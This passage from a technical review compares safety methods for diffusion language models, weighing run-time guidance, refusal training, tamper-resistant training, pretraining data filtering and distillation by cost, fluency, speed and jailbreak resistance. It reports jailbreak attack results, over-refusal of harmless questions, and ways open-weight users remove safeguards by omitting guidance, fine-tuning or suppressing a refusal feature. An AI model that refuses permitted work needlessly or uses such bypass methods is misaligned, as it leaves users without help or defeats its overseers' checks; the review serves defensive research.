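SAD needs no extra runs of the model, but it makes all the text less fluent, and harmless continuations suffer more than toxic ones. SADDER keeps harmless text almost as fluent as before but doubles perplexity on toxic openings. That trade-off is sensible for most users, but less so for someone with a good reason to work with abusive text, such as a moderator. Steering removes more unsafe text, but it badly damages the continuations of toxic openings and nearly doubles the number of runs. Best-of-8 is the safest and keeps the text fluent, but it needs eight times the computation, plus a reward model to score the drafts.

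Best-of-2, which writes two drafts and keeps the safer one, had an unsafe rate only 1.2 points higher than SADDER's, well within the margin of error, and its text was as fluent as the unguided model's. On this test, SADDER's advantage over best-of-2 is that it needs half as many generator runs. Using both methods together lowered the unsafe rate to 26.7% with 64 evaluations, close to the 24.7% that best-of-4 reached with 128, but perplexity on toxic openings rose to 28.8.

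Guidance was more efficient on BeaverTails prompts. SAD lowered the unsafe rate of Dream's Base version from 38.7% to 22.7% with 32 evaluations. Best-of-4 reached 26.3% with 128, and best-of-8 reached 20.0% with 256. SAD nearly doubled perplexity, from 12.7 to 23.7, but an operator with little computing power might accept that increase.

Yusuf, Shin and colleagues chose the settings for each method by unsafe rate alone and measured the effect on harmless text afterwards. A search that also considered fluency might find gentler settings. Perplexity is also a poor measure of whether the model can still reason or write code.

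### Running time

Some of the cost of guidance only appears on a clock. In the 100-prompt test on MDLM, where SAD and Feynman–Kac steering with eight drafts reached unsafe rates of 33% and 32%, Yusuf, Jiang and Park also recorded the time each method took:

| Method | Time for the test | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 15 minutes | 49.0 |
| SAD | 18 minutes | 34.6 |
| Best of 8 | 2.0 hours | 51.3 |
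| Feynman–Kac, 8 drafts | 8.7 hours | 42.6 |

Feynman–Kac steering took about 29 times as long as SAD. Writing eight drafts explains only part of this gap, since best-of-8 also writes eight and took less than a quarter as long as Feynman–Kac steering. The rest presumably comes from completing and scoring trial texts along the way. A more efficient implementation might remove much of that extra time, but writing eight drafts would still take nearly seven times as long as SAD.

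SAD lowers perplexity here relative to the unguided model, whereas it raises perplexity on LLaDA. The lower perplexity isn't good evidence that SAD improves the writing, because bland or repetitive text is also easy to predict, and the output became slightly less similar to the real continuations of harmless openings.

On LLaDA, guiding 64 of the 256 steps lowered output from 0.382 to 0.313 sequences per second. Each answer took about 3.2 seconds instead of 2.6, which works out to about 9 extra milliseconds per guided step. An ordinary step takes about 10 milliseconds, so guidance nearly doubles the time a step takes. Increasing the negation set from 100 references to 5,000 changed the speed by at most 2.3%, so an operator can save more time by guiding fewer steps than by collecting fewer examples.

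The current version of Lee and Han's steering method has a similar overhead. Lee, Han and Kim measured 19.5% more computation on LLaDA under the DIJA attack when the system checks the answer once, and 39.4% more when it checks after every block. The extra checks lowered attack success from 59.3% to 52.6%.

### Refusals that disappear

Guidance can also change how often a model refuses, and a change in either direction may be a problem. As with LLaDA-1.5, SAD removed most of LLaDA Instruct's stock refusals when WildJailbreak requests were used without DIJA or PAD, cutting them from 87.4% of responses to 6.6%. The HarmBench classifier labelled 4.6% of responses harmful without SAD and 4.2% with it. At least 89% of the guided responses therefore contained no stock refusal and were not labelled harmful.

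These responses could be refusals worded differently, harmless discussion, nonsense, or harmful content that the classifier missed. Yusuf, Jiang and Park describe a shift from flat refusals to "topical engagement", in which the model discusses the subject. The results differed in two of their published examples, both produced under attack. In one, the guided LLaDA was asked to encourage violence and instead wrote steps for a message against it. In the other, the guided Dream was asked for a campaign against hiring disabled people, and it added material about diversity and stereotypes but kept the aim of bringing more able-bodied candidates into the workplace. Llama-Guard labelled the second answer safe, and Yusuf, Jiang and Park think that label was at least partly wrong.

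Llama-Guard's ratings show some sign of harm that the HarmBench classifier might miss. On AdvBench's plain harmful requests, adding SAD to a self-reminder raised the share of LLaDA's responses that Llama-Guard rated unsafe from 0% to 6.0%, or about 31 of 520. Yusuf, Jiang and Park suspect that Llama-Guard is reacting to the new style, but acknowledge they can't rule out real harm without human annotation. One person could settle the question in an afternoon by reading the 31 responses.

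SAD doesn't seem to reduce refusals in every case. When Yusuf, Shin and colleagues ran it on the unsafe questions from XSTest, 93.7% of LLaDA Instruct's answers opened with a stock refusal, the same share as without guidance.

The negation sets may explain part of the difference. In the WildJailbreak test, the set consisted of a Llama model's responses to HarmBench's harmful requests, and Yusuf, Jiang and Park describe no step for removing refusals. If some of those responses contain refusals such as "I cannot", SAD steers the model away from those words as if they were unsafe. Yusuf, Shin and colleagues did filter refusals out of their set, but SADDER with a warm-up (the variant that begins with ordinary SAD) still made stock refusals much rarer with that set, so unfiltered refusals can't be the whole explanation. The prompts and guidance strengths also differed. An operator should still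 search a negation set for refusals before using it.

### Refusals of harmless questions

Dream's Instruct version refuses harmless questions unusually often, so it has the most room to improve if guidance reduces refusals. The table gives XSTest results in per cent. The phrase detector used here checks only how an answer begins.

| Method on Dream | Harmless questions refused (WildGuard) | Harmless questions refused (phrases) | Harmful answers to unsafe questions (WildGuard) |
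|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 55.5 | 44.9 | 0.0 |
| SAD | 58.0 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| SADDER | 41.1 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| SADDER with warm-up | 17.9 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Correction at random positions | 39.2 | 22.5 | 1.3 |
| DiffuGuard | 64.1 | 6.7 | 23.2 |

With the warm-up, SADDER would lead Dream to answer about 94 more of the 250 harmless questions, but also to give harmful answers to about 14 of the 200 unsafe ones. Few operators would accept that trade-off for a model that had given no harmful answers before. SADDER's results without the warm-up look better, but WildGuard failed to return a valid label for a quarter of the answers to harmless questions. Among questions whose answers had valid labels both with and without guidance, the refusal rate fell by only 8.6 percentage points.

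Correcting random positions reduced refusals about as much as using SADDER's gate. This suggests that much of the reduction comes from disrupting Dream's tendency to refuse, rather than from better distinguishing harmless questions from harmful ones. On LLaDA, which refuses fewer harmless questions than Dream before any correction, the warm-up variant lowered the refusal rate on these questions from 20.7% to 16.3%, with no sign of more harmful answers.

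The DiffuGuard row shows that a phrase detector can be badly misleading. DiffuGuard nearly eliminates needless refusals when they are counted by stock phrases, but makes them more common when they are counted by WildGuard's labels. The phrase detector may miss garbled refusals because they no longer begin with a recognisable phrase, though WildGuard's labels are also doubtful on garbled text.

### Mathematics and other benchmarks

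Lee, Han and Kim tested whether steering and rewriting harm ordinary abilities. The table shows scores in per cent without their method and then with it. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems than GSM8K. They used gpt-oss-20B rather than WildGuard to count refusals, so their XSTest figures aren't comparable with those from WildGuard.

| Model | Refusals on XSTest | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
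| LLaDA | 11.5 → 13.8 | 82.5 → 73.0 | 34.7 → 34.5 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 12.0 → 15.0 | 82.5 → 78.5 | 35.6 → 35.8 |
| Dream | 32.9 → 23.7 | 33.9 → 31.7 | 16.2 → 15.6 |

Lee, Han and Kim conclude that the method preserves general ability, with most of the damage limited to LLaDA on GSM8K. That loss is large, at about one in nine of the problems LLaDA could solve before. By comparison, A2D lowered LLaDA's mathematics average by less than one point.

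False alarms are one possible cause, since a rewrite would probably blank out some of the numbers in a mathematics problem. Consistent with this, the models with lower thresholds for triggering a rewrite lost more points. LLaDA lost 9.5 points with a threshold of 12% estimated risk, LLaDA-1.5 lost 4.0 at 25%, and Dream lost 2.2 at about 39%. But three models with different classifiers aren't enough to establish the cause, and it is unclear why MATH-500 would be unaffected.

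The refusal figures would not reveal this kind of damage. The judge is instructed to count any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, even an irrelevant one, so a fluent reply to a different question would be recorded as a success. When Lee, Han and Kim blanked the entire prompt in flagged cases, leaving the model no question to answer, refusals on XSTest reached only 17.0%.

Other run-time defences did worse. DiffuGuard lowered LLaDA's GSM8K score from 82.5% to 12.7%, but left Dream's unchanged at 33.9%. Li and colleagues had found that DiffuGuard preserved both models' abilities, so the result on LLaDA may again depend on the settings. A self-reminder barely changed mathematics scores but raised LLaDA's refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 11.5% to 84.6%. The reminder had defended against PAD better than SAD did on every model tested, but the increase in refusals is a strong reason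 not to choose it on attack results alone.

### Paying once or on every answer

Training costs a developer computation once, while guidance costs an operator a little on every answer. If training takes an amount of computation $C$ and guidance adds $c$ to each answer, training becomes cheaper after

$$N = \frac{C}{c}$$

answers. Two training runs give an idea of the range.

MOSA, a form of refusal training, took Xie and colleagues about 12 minutes on two graphics processors, or 1,440 processor-seconds. SAD adds about 0.58 seconds to a 256-token answer from LLaDA. If the processors are equally fast, MOSA's training takes less processor time than SAD adds over about 2,500 or more such answers.

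LLaDA-1.5's preference training took less than 0.5% of the computation used for LLaDA's original training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running the finished model takes two per parameter for each token in each pass. For 8 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion tokens, the original training took about $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so preference training took at most about $5.5 \times 10^{20}$. Generating an unguided answer of 256 tokens in 256 passes takes about $10^{15}$ operations, ignoring the prompt.

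| Run-time method | Extra cost per answer | Break-even, MOSA | Break-even, LLaDA-1.5's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD, 64 of 256 steps | 22% | 2,500 answers | 2.4 million answers |
| Steering and rewriting | 19.5% | 2,800 answers | 2.7 million answers |
| Best of 8 | 700% | 80 answers | 75,000 answers |

The calculation assumes that the overhead measured for each method also applies to answers of this length. It compares only computation, although the methods differ in how much safety they provide, and it leaves out the cost of collecting data, which may well exceed the computing cost of a small training run. Even so, a popular service would quickly exceed any of these numbers, while a researcher who needs a few hundred answers from a frozen checkpoint would save computation by using SAD.

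Avoiding retraining whenever the rules change is less of an advantage if retraining takes little computing. If each retraining took as much computing as MOSA's, an operator could retrain for every new rule and still use less computing overall, provided each rule applied to more than a few thousand answers. Retuning SAD's strength for a new negation set also takes computing. Yusuf, Shin and colleagues considered nine strengths for LLaDA's Base version, including zero, and had a development set of 300 prompts. Trying every strength once on every prompt would take 2,700 answers, which is about the break-even point, although training runs need tuning too.

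An operator can reduce the computation guidance requires by using it selectively. If a detector such as ReFuse flags 1% of prompts and only those get eight drafts, the average overhead falls from 700% to 7%, plus the detector's own computation. Guidance would then take 7.5 million answers, rather than 75,000, to use as much computation as LLaDA-1.5's training. Answers to most harmless prompts would also lose no quality, but attacks that the detector misses would get no guidance.

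### What happens to the speed

Speed is a main reason to choose a diffusion model, but most of these measurements come from settings that don't use that advantage. Yusuf, Shin and colleagues generated 32 tokens in 32 passes; Lee, Han and Kim generated 128 in 128; and Yusuf, Jiang and Park timed LLaDA generating 256 in 256. These are all one token per pass, the same as an autoregressive model, whereas DiffusionGemma averages about 20 tokens per pass.

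Suppose an operator applied SAD to a model that finishes a block in 12 passes, and guided the first quarter, or three passes. If a guided pass took nearly twice as long as an ordinary one, the answer would take about 22% longer, so the model would keep most of its speed. The safety benefit is much less certain. Three passes leave few chances to correct the output, and corrections made position by position miss more harmful combinations when each pass fills many positions.

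The operator could use more passes so that guidance is applied more often. Going from 12 passes to 48 would cut the average from about 21 tokens per pass to 5 and make generation about four times slower, not counting the time guidance adds. Best-of-8 would reduce DiffusionGemma's 1,500 tokens per second to fewer than 200 if the drafts were written one after another. A processor with spare capacity can write several drafts at once, which helps a single user on a local machine more than a busy server.

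Training adds no work to a denoising pass, so a trained model can keep its full speed. A2D's early refusals save time.

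## What remains when anyone can download the weights

Guidance is code that runs alongside a model, so the downloaded weights don't contain it. The argument's fifth premise is that guidance stays in place after release, and whether it does depends on who controls the sampling code. A company that serves its own model controls that code completely. A business that builds on someone else's weights can add guidance, but someone who downloads the weights to produce harmful text can leave it out.

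### The developer runs the model

When a company serves its own model, as Inception Labs does with Mercury, users can get around guidance only by wording their prompts cleverly. The company can also tighten a rule for every user at once, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Guidance could even outlast preference training when a company lets customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights, as some do. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals, but the company still runs the sampler and can guide the customised model. It is less clear how well that would work. SAD's reference texts don't depend on the weights, but its correction is least reliable when most of the likely answers are unsafe, which is the situation harmful fine-tuning creates. Methods that read hidden states might need new averages or a new classifier for each customised model.

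### A business builds on open weights

DiffusionGemma's Apache 2.0 licence puts no conditions on how people run the model, and Google DeepMind encourages them to adapt it. Its fine-tuning toolkit trains a small number of added parameters on two graphics processors. In one demonstration, this training raised accuracy on Sudoku puzzles from zero to 84.4%. Within weeks of the release, other developers had adapted the model for speech recognition and for drafting radiology reports.

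In its model card, Google encourages such developers to add safeguards that suit their own products. Guidance is an easy way to do this because they already run the sampler, and DiffusionGemma can work with samplers other than the one Google DeepMind recommends. Yusuf, Jiang and Park describe SAD as a complementary safeguard, which suits this case well because it adds to whatever safety training the weights already have.

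The business may need that addition because harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), attacks succeeded more often against Llama 2 and Mistral, two left-to-right models, after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, sentiment labels or code. *DataShield* (2026) suggests this happens because harmless fine-tuning makes a model more willing to comply with requests in general, while leaving its internal recognition of harm intact.

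If the same is true of diffusion models, a detector that reads hidden states could keep working after the refusals have weakened. The ReFuse classifiers that Hazimeh and colleagues trained on LLaDA also worked on LLaDA-1.5, which is a little evidence for this. But LLaDA-1.5's training differed from a business's fine-tuning on its own documents, so the business would still have to check that the detector works.

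A business could also lose guidance by accident. Because DiffusionGemma can still write from left to right, Google DeepMind suggests sending each request to whichever mode suits its difficulty and the time available. Guidance tied to the diffusion sampler wouldn't run on requests sent to the left-to-right mode, so the business would need a separate safeguard for them.

### Someone wants harmful output

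Someone who has the weights and wants harmful text doesn't have to defeat guidance, because the ordinary sampler doesn't include any. Similarly, Stable Diffusion, an image generator released with open weights in 2022, came with a filter that checked finished pictures, but users could switch it off with a small change to the code.

Even if a developer found a way to lock guidance into DiffusionGemma's diffusion sampler, users could avoid it by running the model in its left-to-right mode. That mode is about seven times slower, but it scored higher than the diffusion mode on 19 of the 20 benchmarks in Google DeepMind's main comparison, including AIME 2026, where it scored 84.2% compared with 69.1%.

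For an open model, the main advantage of training over guidance is that trained refusals come with the weights. Anyone who runs the model unaltered gets them automatically, and that probably describes most users. However, *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* finds that refusal in several diffusion language models depends on a simple internal feature, which someone with the weights can suppress.

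Leaving out guidance takes no skill or computation, while removing refusals takes some of both. But once one person has removed them and shared the altered weights, everyone else can download a version that no longer refuses.

### How trained safeguards survive tampering

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's safety remains after someone deliberately tries to remove it. They tampered with 21 open-weight models in nine ways, most of them forms of further fine-tuning, and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and method. They counted only the settings that preserved at least 90% of a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, some models complied with everything but had lost most of their abilities, which would make them much less useful to an attacker.

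An automatic judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully, specifically and convincingly they complied. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it. The models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defence scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In smaller tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.93, so size didn't protect them.

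Tampering also removed most of the difference between models with and without post-training. The post-trained Qwen3-4B reached 0.85 in the worst case, and its Base version reached 0.89. With Llama 3, the tampered Instruct versions scored slightly higher than the Base versions, apparently because they wrote better answers to the harmful requests. Post-training covers much more than refusals, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refusal training, but it suggests that little of that effect survives tampering.

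Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, for instance by simulating an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training. Hossain and colleagues applied seven such methods to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities:

- Four methods left the average harmfulness after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.
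- Two others reduced Llama's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.4 to below 0.1, which is roughly what guessing would achieve, and the tampered models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.
- The seventh, called TAR, lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Some of these methods did better against mild tampering. Hossain and colleagues tested a short round of fine-tuning in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. With carefully chosen settings, the Booster method lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against full-strength fine-tuning, the scores stayed at 0.82 or above. Tamper-resistant training may therefore be worth having for a business whose training data could contain a few bad examples, even though it doesn't stop a determined attacker.

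All the models in these tests generate text from left to right, and there seems to be no comparable test of diffusion language models. Their refusals could be just as fragile. Because A2D covers every stage of completion, undoing it might take more fine-tuning than undoing ordinary refusal training, but it might also take very little. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning separate copies of LLaDA trained with refusal training, preference training or A2D, and recording how quickly each one started to comply with harmful requests.

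### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to undo the refusals. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the pretraining data so that the model never learns it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might relate to biological threats. In the stricter version, they removed every flagged document, which came to 8–9% of the data. In the other version, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the data for the last part of training, and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training and didn't noticeably reduce the models' unrelated abilities.

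The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. That is more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

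Filtered models could still use the missing information to answer questions when O'Brien and colleagues put it in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The tests used multiple-choice questions and similar measures of factual knowledge, which measure the ability to cause harm only indirectly.

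Filtering may become more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep. For their largest models, filtering slowed learning of the removed subject by a factor of 7,000, measured in compute. The models could still learn how to respond to questions about that subject, so filtering doesn't rule out refusal training.

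Experience with biological models is a reason for caution. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans. Other researchers later found that fine-tuning the model on these genomes improved some of the abilities the developers had wanted to prevent. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody knows how much of the lost ability fine-tuning restored.

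These filtering results also come from left-to-right models. Filtering should work for diffusion models too, because a model can't learn facts from text it wasn't trained on, whatever order it writes in. It might also help against DIJA, because a filtered model would have fewer correct details to put in the blanks. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Filtering training data is probably much less useful against the toxic continuations studied in many guidance experiments than against dangerous knowledge. Detailed knowledge of a dangerous subject comes from a limited set of documents, but insults use ordinary words, and a model trained without examples of them could probably learn the style from a little fine-tuning.

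Many diffusion developers also can't filter the pretraining data themselves, because they start from a finished autoregressive model, as was the case with Dream and DiffusionGemma. According to DiffusionGemma's model card, Google filtered the training data to remove child sexual abuse material and certain personal information, and also filtered it for general quality and safety. The card doesn't specify which dangerous subjects, if any, these filters covered, or how well the resulting model resists fine-tuning.

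### Training on guided samples

Guidance could become part of the weights through distillation, in which a developer generates answers with guidance and then trains the model to produce similar answers without it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, alternate between these two steps. Let $\tau$ be a complete denoising run, $r(\tau)$ the reward of its final output, $p_\theta$ the model's distribution over runs and $\eta$ the distribution of guided runs. Leaving out a discount that the paper applies to early steps, the method relies on the inequality

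$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\big[e^{r(\tau)/a}\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \eta}\Big[\frac{r(\tau)}{a} + \log \frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{\eta(\tau)}\Big].$$

The left side is high when the model earns high rewards without guidance. The guidance step keeps the model fixed and chooses $\eta$ to maximize the right side. The best choice is the reward-tilted distribution, which makes the two sides equal. The training step then keeps the guided runs fixed and changes the weights. Only $\log p_\theta(\tau)$ depends on the weights, so this step makes the guided runs more likely. If both steps were exact, the left side could never fall.

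Each new round starts from the improved model and tilts it again. After $k$ perfect rounds, the model's distribution is

$$p_k(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{k\,r(x)/a},$$

so repeating the process has the same effect as dividing $a$ by $k$. It therefore also magnifies mistakes in the reward, just as a stronger tilt does. Lee and colleagues offer a version with a KL penalty that keeps the model closer to the original.

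The test of the method used Stable Diffusion, with a reward for attractive pictures. The table gives the average score with and without guided search at run time. For the original model, the score with search comes from a different search method.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.40 | 7.22 |
| Distilled | 8.04 | 9.18 |
| Distilled, with KL penalty | 6.99 | 8.66 |

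The distilled model scored higher without search than the original did with it. Search still added more than a point, so training hadn't provided all the benefit of guidance. The pictures also became less varied. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a masked diffusion model to design DNA sequences, and their method gave the best balance of reward and diversity of those they compared. Neither experiment involved language or safety.

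Distillation would make computationally heavy guidance more practical for a safety developer. Writing eight drafts for every answer takes a lot of computation for a public service, but a developer could do it once to build a training set, then release a model trained on the results that runs at full speed. The developer would have to remove any guided answers that were still harmful or had become garbled, since the model would learn from those too.

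Distilling guidance into the weights would preserve its effect after release. Everyone who downloaded the weights would get the safer behaviour by default, whichever diffusion sampler they used. With DiffusionGemma, the safer behaviour might also extend to the left-to-right mode, because Google DeepMind's toolkit trains the model both to denoise each text and to predict it one token at a time.

Distilled guidance probably wouldn't add much protection against someone who fine-tunes the model again. Training on guided answers changes the weights in much the same way as training on refusals, and the knowledge behind the harmful answers stays in the model. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether further training undoes the effect, but for now it is best to assume that distilled guidance would be about as easy to remove as a trained refusal.

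Training a new network on the guided answers, instead of adjusting the old one, might give longer-lasting protection. The new weights would not contain knowledge that never appeared in those answers, much as with filtered pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar early experiment by Lee et al. (2025), who used distillation on filtered data to suppress unwanted abilities. It covered models of up to 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps of adversarial fine-tuning. A developer would also have to pay to train a language model from scratch, an expense that guidance was supposed to avoid.
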